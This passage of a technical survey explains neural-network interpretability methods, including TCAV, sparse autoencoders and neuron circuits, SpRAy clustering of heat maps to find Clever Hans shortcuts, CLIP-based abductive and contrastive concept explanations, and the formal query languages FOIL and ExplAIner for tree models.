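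Leino and colleagues reply that completeness is a requirement for attribution, whereas they measure influence. They add that even measures of attribution do not always need it. Game theorists use power indices to divide influence over a vote among the voters. Philip Straffin compared two of these indices, only one of which satisfies completeness, and the appropriate choice depends on how independent the voters are. Leino and colleagues also point out that Integrated Gradients may depend on how a network treats unrealistic inputs. Conductance shares this weakness because it follows the same path from the baseline.

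The reply addresses the example with $-x$, but not the removal experiments, in which Leino and colleagues tested their measure by switching units off. Setting a unit to zero changes the output by roughly its influence times its activation. Removing a unit with a modest influence and a large activation can therefore change the output more than removing one with a large influence that is barely active. Multiplying by the activation also cancels the effect of rescaling a unit's weights. Conductance or a similar product is the better guide for deciding which units to remove, while influence is the right measure of the effect of a small change to a unit.

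The experiments with single inputs provide less evidence about class averages. In those experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues computed influence along the path from the baseline to one input, whereas Leino and colleagues rank units for a class by averaging influence over real photographs of that class.

More than one measure can satisfy completeness for units, just as for pixels. DeepLIFT, an older attribution method that needs no integral, also satisfies it. On a small network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT predicted the effect of removing units better than conductance did, and ran about 37 times faster. But DeepLIFT can give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

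### Testing concepts with TCAV

A user may want to know whether stripes affect a network's "zebra" output even if no single unit detects stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a few months before the paper by Leino and colleagues. The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and records the network's activations for both sets at a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

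The sensitivity of the "zebra" score to stripes is the change in the score for a tiny step in that direction:

$$S(x) = \sum_j v_j \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)}$$

These are the same partial derivatives as in the slice formula, so averaging $S(x)$ over all zebras would give a weighted sum of the units' influences. The TCAV score is instead the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebras, the TCAV score is 0.9.

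A share is easy to understand, but it discards the size of the effect. A concept that raises every zebra's score by a negligible amount gets the maximum share of 1. If a concept strongly raises the score for half of the class and strongly lowers it for the other half, the opposite effects still cancel, and the share is 0.5, the same as for a concept that does not matter.

Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues train the vector for a concept repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time against different random photographs. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test.

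They found that networks associated red with fire engines and arms with dumbbells, and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". In a stricter test, they trained four networks on photographs with captions, some of which were wrong. They estimated how much each network relied on the captions by checking its accuracy on photographs without them. TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. Fifty people who judged this from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

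TCAV also helped explain errors in a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

The main limitation is that the user has to think of the concept. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that a network may represent its inputs very differently from how people do, so a list of human concepts may miss some of what it uses. A vector can also capture more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits in the example photographs.

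### Units with several meanings

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing, so a label like "wheel detector" may be incomplete. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of units that respond to both cellphones and rulers, and *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports one that responds strongly to donuts and carrots.

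The influence measured for a polysemantic unit is still correct, but it is harder to interpret. Suppose a unit responds to both wheels and clock faces. Its influence on "sports car" may come entirely from wheels, but switching it off would also affect how the network recognizes clocks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as a major obstacle to causal tests, because an intervention on the unit affects all of its concepts at once.

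The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction across several units. With two units, a network could represent wheels as (1, 0), water as (0, 1) and fur as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit would respond to both wheels and fur. The network would confuse fur with a mixture of wheels and water, but this would rarely cause errors if wheels and water rarely appear together. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a layer can also contain units with a single meaning, possibly for the most important or frequent concepts.

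### From units to learned features

By 2025, many researchers had replaced single units with features learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations $z$ of one layer. It converts them into a much longer list of features $a$, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations:

$$a = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(z - b)\big), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d\, a + b'$$

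Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input, which encourages each feature to stand for a single thing. Each column of $W_d$ gives one feature's direction in the layer. In the two-unit example, an autoencoder could learn separate features for wheels, water and fur.

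The influence formula applies to these features too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts sparse autoencoders into a language model and adds back the reconstruction error, held fixed, so that the model's outputs do not change. The features then act as units at a slice, and the influence of feature $k$ on an input is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_k} = \sum_j (W_d)_{jk}\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}$$

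This is the sensitivity from TCAV, except that the autoencoder learned the direction instead of a user defining it with examples. The user no longer has to think of the concept in advance, but has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

The usual way to interpret a feature is to look at the images that activate it most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this may fail if the feature does not correspond to a particular part of the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead gives the network a blank white image, switches the feature on, and has a language model describe what it "sees". The description then depends on what the feature does inside the network rather than on the content of images that activate it.

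An autoencoder's learned features give an imperfect reconstruction, and the error term may contain information that the network uses but no feature represents. The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which one broad feature of a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. Training a larger autoencoder can therefore change a ranking of features by influence, even though the network is the same.

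### The return of single units

In 2026, research on language models revived the case for single units, which this literature calls neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". Their quantity of interest was the score of the correct form minus the score of the other form. When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations, nearly all of this difference remained. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of it.

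Sparse autoencoder features had no clear advantage over neurons in this test. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they used the output of each block of neurons, where the activations have already been mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also replaced Integrated Gradients with a method that multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient computed on a simplified version of the model. This method satisfies completeness, so recent practice in choosing which units to keep is closer to the approach of Dhamdhere and colleagues than to that of Leino and colleagues. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

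Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many learned features are close copies of single neurons. They examined 13 transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a block of neurons computes instead of reconstructing its activations. In the later layers, features that matched a single neuron accounted for roughly half or more of all feature activity in many of these transcoders. These features also reappeared most reliably when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Such matches were much less common in early layers.

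Their results also show that a typical neuron was about as easy to interpret as a learned feature at its strongest activations, but noticeably more mixed over its full range. Learned features were far better at detecting specific two-word phrases. The best feature responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. A user can therefore start with single neurons in the later layers of a language model, as long as they are named only by their strongest responses, and use learned features for very specific concepts.

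## Building a class-level explanation from many single-input ones

Averaging influence over a class combines all the ways the network recognises that class, even if the influence is measured for internal units instead of pixels. Suppose a network recognises half of all horses by their riders and the other half by a fence. Riders and fences would then each have moderate average influence, just as they would if the network used a little of both in every photograph. To tell these cases apart, one can explain each photograph separately and then group or count the explanations.

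### Clustering heat maps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped heat maps with a method they call spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. The analyst first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heat map for every photograph of a class. The analyst then shrinks all the maps to the same size, 20 by 20 cells in the main analysis, and links each map to the few others that resemble it most.

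The links then have to be turned into a number of groups. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise, and let $W$ be the matrix of these values. Let $D$ be a matrix with each map's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SpRAy computes the eigenvalues, a list of characteristic numbers, of

$$L = D - W$$

Each group with no links to the other maps adds one eigenvalue of exactly zero. For example, if three of five maps link to each other and the other two link to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have some connection. A weak link of 0.1 between the two groups would raise the second zero to about 0.08, still far below 2. The analyst therefore looks for a few values near zero followed by a jump, known as the eigengap, and counts the values before the jump. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled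 version of $L$ so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

A standard clustering algorithm then groups the maps, and a person looks at examples from each group to work out what they have in common. Many users also plot the maps as points with t-SNE, which places similar items close together.

### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in several regions of the image and takes a weighted sum of the results. On horses, their average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was almost the same, at 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

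SpRAy found four strategies behind the Fisher vector classifier's answer "horse":

- a horse and rider
- a copyright tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a copyright tag in wide photographs

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag near the bottom edge, because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag barely affected the neural network's output.

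The separate groups appeared only in the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps. The raw horse photographs formed a single dense cluster, so clustering them would not have revealed these groups. The neural network's heat maps also formed a single dense cluster.

Someone who looked at only a few heat maps could easily have missed the tag. If a fifth of the photographs have it, five random photographs will all lack it about a third of the time. Still, the horse example does not prove that SpRAy is necessary, because researchers had already found the tag by inspecting individual heat maps. The average heat map for horses was also bright near the bottom left corner, where the tag usually appears.

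A second discovery is better evidence for the value of clustering. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps from all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy revealed it as a separate cluster, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

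Averaging heat maps works well enough when a classifier has only one strategy for a class. The Fisher vector classifier recognised almost every boat by the water at the bottom of the photograph, which is also where the average heat map was brightest. Some boats even counted as evidence against "boat" because they hid the water behind them. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", and the heat map showed strong evidence against "boat".

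A weakness of SpRAy is that it compares heat maps position by position. It probably split the single strategy of relying on the tag into two clusters because the tag appears in different places in upright and wide photographs. A wheel that can appear anywhere in the photograph is less likely to produce a clear cluster than tags or padding, which appear in predictable places.

### From clusters to corrections

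*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger collections. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. SpRAy's eigenvalue calculation also gives each heat map a set of coordinates, which the original method left largely unused. The new version passes these coordinates to t-SNE or a similar technique, so the picture the analyst inspects already reflects the cluster analysis.

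Other researchers use the clusters to correct the network. In a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation, the user computes a concept vector for the tag or other artefact, then either removes that direction from the network's activations or retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to it. This requires labelling each training photograph by whether it contains the artefact, and SpRAy can supply these labels a whole cluster at a time.

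Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy by running each correction method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They found that SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or when one group was much smaller than the others. Even so, they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand. The most consistently effective correction, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, needs no group labels. It adds altered images to the training data to break the link between the artefact and the class.

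These tests were deliberately hard. They used little data, and the artefacts almost always accompanied one class. Photographs that break such a pattern are the most informative, but there may be too few of them to form a cluster. The horse tag was easier to find because only a fifth of the class had it.

### Describing images with concepts from CLIP

A person still has to interpret each SpRAy cluster. Canizales and colleagues avoid this step by building explanations from named concepts. Two photographs of ships can then have the same explanation, "harbour", even if the harbour is in a different place in each, and a computer can count how often each explanation occurs.

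The concept vectors come from CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and gives a photograph and its caption similar ones. To get the vector for "harbour", the method inserts the word into dozens of caption templates, such as "a photo of a harbour", and averages the resulting vectors. Because CLIP places images and text in separate regions, the method also subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each concept vector. Unlike TCAV, which needs example photographs for every concept, it needs only the word.

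The network under study turns an image into an embedding, an internal representation that it passes to its last layer. Canizales and colleagues fit one linear map from these embeddings to CLIP's and another from CLIP's back to the network's. They can then map an embedding into CLIP's space, erase a concept there, map the result back and classify it with the network's last layer.

The translation loses some information. The researchers checked it with separately trained concept detectors, similar to those in TCAV.

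| Strength of "horns" in the network | ResNet18 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| After translation to CLIP and back | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Same, with "horns" erased in CLIP's space | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Erasing the concept lowered its strength in both networks, but not to zero. For VGG19, the translation itself had a larger effect than the erasure.

### Three ways to erase a concept

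The simplest way to erase "sea" from an embedding is to subtract the part that points in the direction of "sea". But concept vectors overlap, so this also changes related concepts. Suppose the vector for "sea" is (1, 0), the vector for "harbour" is (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding is (2, 1). The embedding's dot product with each vector is 2. Subtracting the "sea" part leaves (0, 1), whose dot product with "harbour" is 0.8.

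Canizales and colleagues propose a method called Ortho, which sets the erased concepts to zero, keeps the dot products with all the others and otherwise changes the embedding as little as possible. If the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors and $t$ lists the desired dot products, the new embedding is

$$r = z - C\,(C^\top C)^{+}\,(C^\top z - t)$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which takes the place of an ordinary inverse when none exists. In the example, $t = (0, 2)$ and the result is (0, 2.5), so "sea" drops to 0 and "harbour" stays at 2. Ortho protects only the concepts on the list, however. Erasing "sea" can still change anything the list leaves out.

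They also tested two existing methods. SPLiCE rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of a few concepts and leaves out the ones to erase. The rebuilt embedding can produce a different label even when no concepts are left out. This happened so often with VGG19 that they dropped SPLiCE for that network. LEACE uses training examples to find the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. It has the strongest guarantee but needs a new calculation for every combination of concepts.

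### Sets that keep or change the label

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the network's label, whatever happens to the other concepts. A contrastive explanation, in the formal sense, is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure is enough to change the label. It answers a different question from "why P rather than Q?", because the user does not choose Q and the new label can be any other label.

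Suppose the vocabulary contains only "hull", "sea" and "harbour", and the network outputs "ship" if the embedding keeps "hull" or keeps both "sea" and "harbour". The abductive explanations are {hull} and {sea, harbour}, and the contrastive ones are {hull, sea} and {hull, harbour}. Erasing any one concept leaves the label unchanged, so testing one concept at a time would suggest that none of the three matters.

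To state this formally, let $V$ be the vocabulary, $k$ the original label and $y(A)$ the label when the embedding keeps only the concepts in $A$. A set $X$ is enough to keep the label if

$$y(A) = k \quad \text{for every } A \text{ with } X \subseteq A \subseteq V$$

An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that meets this condition and contains no smaller set that also meets it. Checking the condition directly is infeasible for a realistic vocabulary. With 300 concepts and a set of 10, there are $2^{290}$ ways to keep or erase the other 290.

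Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the network's last layer is monotonic. If the label is $k$, restoring an erased concept never changes it to something else. It is then enough to erase everything outside $X$ and run the last layer once. If the label is still $k$, the other concepts can return one by one, in any combination, without changing it. Similarly, one test shows whether erasing $X$ changes the label:

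$$y(X) = k \qquad \text{and} \qquad y(V \setminus X) \neq k$$

The first test is for abductive explanations and the second for contrastive ones.

The assumption is doubtful in principle, because a restored concept may favour another class. To test it, Canizales and colleagues took the 50 most common abductive explanations for each of several sets of images and restored ten random concepts, one at a time. The label stayed the same in 99% of the checks for the best set, in 65% to 76% for four others, and in only 53% for rivers that ResNet18 had mistaken for annual crops. The researchers conclude that the property holds in the great majority of cases, but the rivers are an exception. An abductive explanation from this method therefore guarantees that its concepts keep the label when every other concept on the list is removed, but how likely they are to keep it in other combinations varies.

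Contrastive explanations depend less on the monotonicity assumption. If erasing only some of the concepts in $X$ changes the label, then $X$ was not minimal, so we only need to test erasing all of $X$. But two of the three search algorithms shrink a set by removing one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, they can miss a smaller set that works only when two concepts are removed together.

### Three ways to search

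The simplest algorithm, NaiveEnum, tries each concept on its own and then every pair. With 300 concepts, that means up to 45,150 sets per image. It skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found, and it stops at pairs to keep the search manageable.

XpEnum finds longer explanations by using the fact that every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. In the ship example, the minimal sets that share a concept with both {hull, sea} and {hull, harbour} are {hull} and {sea, harbour}, which are exactly the abductive explanations. XpEnum proposes a set that overlaps with every contrastive explanation found so far and checks whether the label stays the same when all other concepts are erased. If it does, the algorithm shrinks the set to an abductive explanation. If the label changes, the algorithm shrinks the erased concepts to a new contrastive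 explanation. Canizales and colleagues stopped after 250 rounds.

XpSatEnum takes the explanations that XpEnum found for each image in the set and tests them on all the other images. For cars that ResNet18 labelled correctly, this raised the average number of abductive explanations per image from 43 to 548 with Ortho. Without this step, an explanation can look rare only because the search never tried it on most images.

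### Counting explanations over a behaviour

The last step is to count how many images share each explanation. The count covers a behaviour $B$, a set of images with a common outcome, such as trucks that the network mislabels. Each concept also gets a sign. It is positive if the embedding points towards the concept vector and negative if it points away. For a set of concepts $X$ with signs $s$, the histogram of abductive explanations is

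$$h(X, s) = \big|\{v \in B : X \text{ is an abductive explanation of } v \text{ with signs } s\}\big|$$

A second histogram counts the contrastive explanations. It shows opposite effects as separate entries, whereas they could cancel out in an average. One image can count towards hundreds of entries, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

Canizales and colleagues tested the method on five networks. A ResNet18 and a VGG19 were adapted to RIVAL10, a set of photographs of animals and objects. Another ResNet18 and VGG19 were adapted to EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The fifth network was CLIP itself, which chooses the class whose name best matches the image. For each network, they randomly chose one class that it labelled correctly and one kind of error, and used at most 700 images for each. The vocabularies contained 150 to 300 concepts.

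The table shows some of the most common explanations.

| Images | Network | Concept | Effect | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, correct | ResNet18 | taxi (+) | enough to keep the label | 86% |
| Cars, correct | ResNet18 | flight (−) | enough to keep the label | 88% |
| Trucks, mislabelled | ResNet18 | taxi (+) | erasing it changes the label | 70% |
| Deer, correct | CLIP | hunting (+) | enough to keep the label | 74% |
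| Annual crops, correct | ResNet18 | plate (+) | enough to keep the label | 99% |
| Lakes labelled "pasture" | VGG19 | sea (+) | erasing it changes the label | 100% |

The first four rows make sense. A negative value for "flight" probably helps the network rule out planes and birds, which are also classes in RIVAL10. The result for trucks suggests that the network misclassifies trucks that look too much like taxis, although erasing "taxi" does not necessarily change the label to "truck".

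The last two rows are harder to believe. "Plate" has no obvious connection with crops, and "sea" pushes a lake towards "pasture" when one would expect the opposite. Erasing "smoke", "comet" or "dust" also changed the label of every one of these lake images. Perhaps the images are so close to the boundary between two classes that almost any edit changes the label, or perhaps the poor translation between VGG19 and CLIP caused these results. Erasing random vectors, similar to the random comparisons in TCAV, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

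### Stability, coverage and length

To test whether the common explanations hold beyond the images that produced them, Canizales and colleagues split each behaviour at random into two halves. They listed the most common explanations in each half, then divided the number that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either. If two lists of five have four explanations in common, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. For lists of one to five explanations, they found that the most common ones were stable in most cases, though some scores were zero.

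A stable list is good evidence that the explanations did not arise by chance from a few images. It doesn't show that they are correct, because a fault in the concept vectors or the erasure method would affect both halves in the same way. When images from several behaviours were mixed, each explanation covered a much smaller share, so the common explanations were at least specific to their behaviours.

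The searches found hundreds or thousands of explanations, but a few were enough to cover most images. For each of the four behaviours the researchers examined most closely, at least one erasure method covered every image with five explanations or fewer. The next best method usually needed ten or fewer. An analyst can therefore read the histogram by starting with the few entries at the top and treating the long tail as special cases.

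Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for large sets is unnecessary. But their way of counting probably accounts for part of this pattern. Two sets of five concepts that differ in only one concept count as different explanations, so longer explanations are less likely to match across images. A network could rely on much the same six concepts in every image without any one set of six becoming common.

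The coverage figures also exclude some images. The researchers kept an image only if it had at least the trivial explanation, meaning that erasing every concept in the vocabulary changed the network's answer. If the network still answered "deer" after that, the vocabulary did not contain what the network relied on, and they dropped the image. For CLIP on RIVAL10, with a vocabulary of 150 concepts, up to 25% of images failed this test with each erasure method. "Every image" therefore means every image that the vocabulary could explain. Some sets were also very small. The published shares for deer that VGG19 mistook for cars are all multiples of 20%, which suggests a set of about five images.

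When several methods found explanations, the words at the top of the list also often differed between methods. LEACE produced practically no abductive explanations to compare with the others. With XpEnum, it often reached the ten-hour limit before finding any, while Ortho and SPLiCE took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images. NaiveEnum was faster with LEACE, but keeping one or two concepts was almost never enough to preserve the label.

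### What the words refer to

The answers can contain only words from the chosen vocabulary. Canizales and colleagues started with about 13,000 words that are common in captions of everyday photographs. They removed near-duplicates and words too similar to the class names, then kept the words that were most strongly present or absent in the images. This list suits photographs of cars and deer better than satellite images. If a network recognises crops by a texture that has no word on the list, the method can only return the words with the closest vectors, which may be how "plate" became the best explanation for fields. An expert in satellite images could supply a better list without changing the method.

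How CLIP represents a word can also affect the result. A common explanation for ships combined a positive "bay" with a negative "velvet". Canizales and colleagues suggest that "velvet" rules out the other meaning of "bay", a colour of horse, and that the network may separate the two meanings internally. A simpler possibility is that CLIP's vector for "bay" mixes both meanings, and "velvet" corrects it.

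The researchers also tried to remove concepts from the images themselves. They used an image generator to replace the sea and freight in photographs of ships, and made similar edits to photographs of deer, cars and frogs. Erasing the same concepts from the embeddings had changed the label, but 96% of the edited images kept their original label. The concepts were still positively present in the embeddings of the edited images. An explanation that contains "sea" therefore refers to a direction in the embedding, which can remain active even when the photograph shows no sea.

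## Formal languages for stating questions, and the cost of answering them

Canizales and colleagues relied on an assumption of monotonicity that sometimes failed when they searched for explanations. Researchers who work with simpler models can avoid this assumption. They query the trained model much as an analyst queries a database. The user writes a question in a formal language, and a program computes the answer from the model. Researchers can then prove or refute two common complaints about explanation methods, that they can't express a certain question or that they take too long to answer it. They do this by proving whether any formula in the language expresses the question, and how the computation needed to answer it grows with the size of the model.

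### One small model in full

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have an income ($x_1$) and also either own a home ($x_2$) or have a guarantor ($x_3$). Each feature is 1 or 0, and the model is

$$f = x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The applicant (1, 1, 0) has an income and a home but no guarantor, and gets a yes. Income and home suffice for this, because a guarantor would make no difference.

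In general, a set of features $S$ is sufficient at an input $x$ if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take:

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z$$

Here the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and the rest take theirs from $z$. Abductive and contrastive explanations work as they did for concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, and a contrastive one is a minimal set $S$ for which some change to $S$ alone changes the output:

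$$f(z_S;\, x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some input } z$$

The applicant (1, 1, 0) has one abductive explanation, {income, home}, and two contrastive ones, {income} and {home}, because losing either would lead to rejection.

The applicant (0, 0, 0), who has no income, home or guarantor, has two abductive explanations, {income} and {home, guarantor}. Lacking an income is enough for a rejection, and so is lacking both a home and a guarantor. Neither set contains the other, so both are minimal, but {income} is smaller.

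One kind of global explanation lists every minimal condition that guarantees an answer. For example, "$x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$" guarantees a yes, as does "$x_1=1$ and $x_3=1$". "$x_1=0$" guarantees a no, as does "$x_2=0$ and $x_3=0$". Each condition is an abductive explanation of the answer for every applicant who meets it, so the list is all the local abductive explanations with duplicates removed.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses a different global definition. Its global sufficient reason is a set of features, without values, that is sufficient at every input. For the lender, this set has to contain all three features, because each decides the outcome for some applicant. Its global contrastive reason is a set of features that can reverse the decision for every applicant. Income and home together can do this, and so can income and guarantor. Income alone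 can't, because the applicant (1, 0, 0) is refused with or without it.

### What FOIL cannot express

FOIL (first-order interpretability logic) dates from 2021. Its variables stand for partial inputs such as (1, 1, ⊥), where ⊥ marks a feature left open. It has only two basic relations: $\text{Pos}(x)$ holds if $x$ is a complete input that the model classifies as positive, and $x \subseteq y$ holds if $y$ agrees with $x$ wherever $x$ has a value. Users combine these with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every".

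For instance, a partial input guarantees a yes if every complete input that extends it gets one:

$$\text{AllPos}(y) := \forall z\,\big((y \subseteq z \wedge \text{Full}(z)) \rightarrow \text{Pos}(z)\big)$$

The partial input (1, 1, ⊥) passes this test for the lender's model, and (1, ⊥, ⊥) fails. With $\text{AllPos}$ and its counterpart $\text{AllNeg}$, a user can write a formula $\text{wAXp}(x, y)$ for "$y$ is sufficient at $x$". An abductive explanation is then

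$$\text{AXp}(x, y) := \text{wAXp}(x, y) \wedge \forall z\,\big(z \subset y \rightarrow \neg\,\text{wAXp}(x, z)\big)$$

where $z \subset y$ means that $z$ keeps only some of the values in $y$.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *EXPLAINER* that FOIL has two limits. Both hold even for decision trees, which test one feature at a time and which people usually consider easy to interpret.

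No FOIL formula defines the smallest abductive explanation. The proof uses a model with two blocks of features that outputs yes if either block consists entirely of ones. If every feature is 1, there are two abductive explanations, one for each block. The second block is a smallest explanation if the blocks are equally long, but not if it has one more feature than the first. A correct formula would have to distinguish these cases for blocks of any length. But a formula has a fixed number of nested quantifiers ("there is" and "for every"), and each only introduces one more partial input. If the blocks are long enough, that fixed number of partial inputs is too small to detect a difference of one feature.

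The other limit is the amount of computation needed to answer a question. Some questions need only one search, such as "is there an applicant with an income whom the model rejects?". Anyone given such an applicant can check the answer quickly. Problems of this kind make up the class NP. Other questions contain a search within a search, such as "is there a way to fix these ten features so that every way of filling in the others gives a yes?". Checking one proposal means ruling out every counterexample. Each further switch between "there is" and "for every" leads to a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that every level is harder than the one below.

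Arenas and colleagues prove that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, there is a FOIL formula that is at least as hard to evaluate on decision trees as any problem at that level. Good software exists for the lowest level in the form of SAT solvers, which take a logical formula and either find values that make it true or report that there are none. But if the hierarchy's levels are all distinct, as is widely believed, some FOIL queries can't be evaluated efficiently even by a program that can call a perfect SAT solver a reasonable number of times.

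### ExplAIner

Arenas and colleagues therefore designed a language called ExplAIner, which adds to FOIL's vocabulary but restricts how users can combine quantifiers. The main addition is a relation $x \preceq y$, which holds if $y$ has values for at least as many features as $x$. It lets a user compare sizes, so replacing $\subset$ by the strict version $\prec$ in the formula above defines the smallest abductive explanation:

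$$\text{mAXp}(x, y) := \text{wAXp}(x, y) \wedge \forall z\,\big(z \prec y \rightarrow \neg\,\text{wAXp}(x, z)\big)$$

The language also treats $\text{AllPos}$ and $\text{AllNeg}$ as basic relations.

ExplAIner has three layers. Formulas in the lowest layer use only $\subseteq$ and $\preceq$. They are about partial inputs rather than the model, and a program can evaluate them quickly. The middle layer adds $\text{AllPos}$, $\text{AllNeg}$ and "there is". It allows "for every" only over partial inputs that specify a single feature's value, and there are two of these per feature. The top layer joins formulas from the middle layer with "and", "or" and "not". A user can therefore say "there is no smaller sufficient set", but cannot nest an unrestricted "for every" inside a "there is".

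This is enough for all the notions of explanation that Arenas and colleagues consider. The table gives the answers for two of the lender's applicants.

| Query | (1, 1, 1), approved | (0, 0, 0), rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {$x_1,x_2$}, {$x_1,x_3$} | {$x_1$}, {$x_2,x_3$} |
| Smallest abductive explanation | either of the two | {$x_1$} |
| Contrastive explanations | {$x_1$}, {$x_2,x_3$} | {$x_1,x_2$}, {$x_1,x_3$} |
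| Nearest input with the other answer | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1) |
| Farthest input with the same answer | (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Features in every sufficient set | $x_1$ | none |
| Features in some abductive explanation | all three | all three |

(Arenas and colleagues write a contrastive explanation as the features that keep their values, and so look for a maximal set. The table lists the features that change.)

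A program can evaluate any ExplAIner query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver. That number may grow with the length of the query but not with the size of the model. Each call can still be slow, since no known SAT algorithm is fast in every case. Arenas and colleagues argue that the running time is acceptable because tree-based models are often of moderate size, and SAT solvers have already computed explanations for them.

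The guarantee also requires a fast way to check $\text{AllPos}$ and $\text{AllNeg}$. For a decision tree, this means checking whether all the leaves that the partial input can still reach give the same answer. Certain logical circuits and restricted kinds of formula also allow a fast check, but neural networks generally do not. Bassan and colleagues list checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a network's prediction as coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution.

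### Finding an explanation instead of checking one

To evaluate a query, the user supplies a candidate, such as {income, home}, and learns whether it is an explanation. Users usually want the program to find an explanation for them. Arenas and colleagues prove that for some ExplAIner queries, finding one is much harder than checking one. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a low level, no program can find the answers with a number of SAT calls that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

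Arenas and colleagues therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL. The user states a condition from ExplAIner's middle layer and an order of preference, such as "fewer features is better". The program finds any partial input that meets the condition, deciding one feature at a time with at most two SAT calls each. It then looks for a better one and repeats this until there is none. They prove that the sequence of improvements cannot be very long, so the total number of calls stays polynomial.

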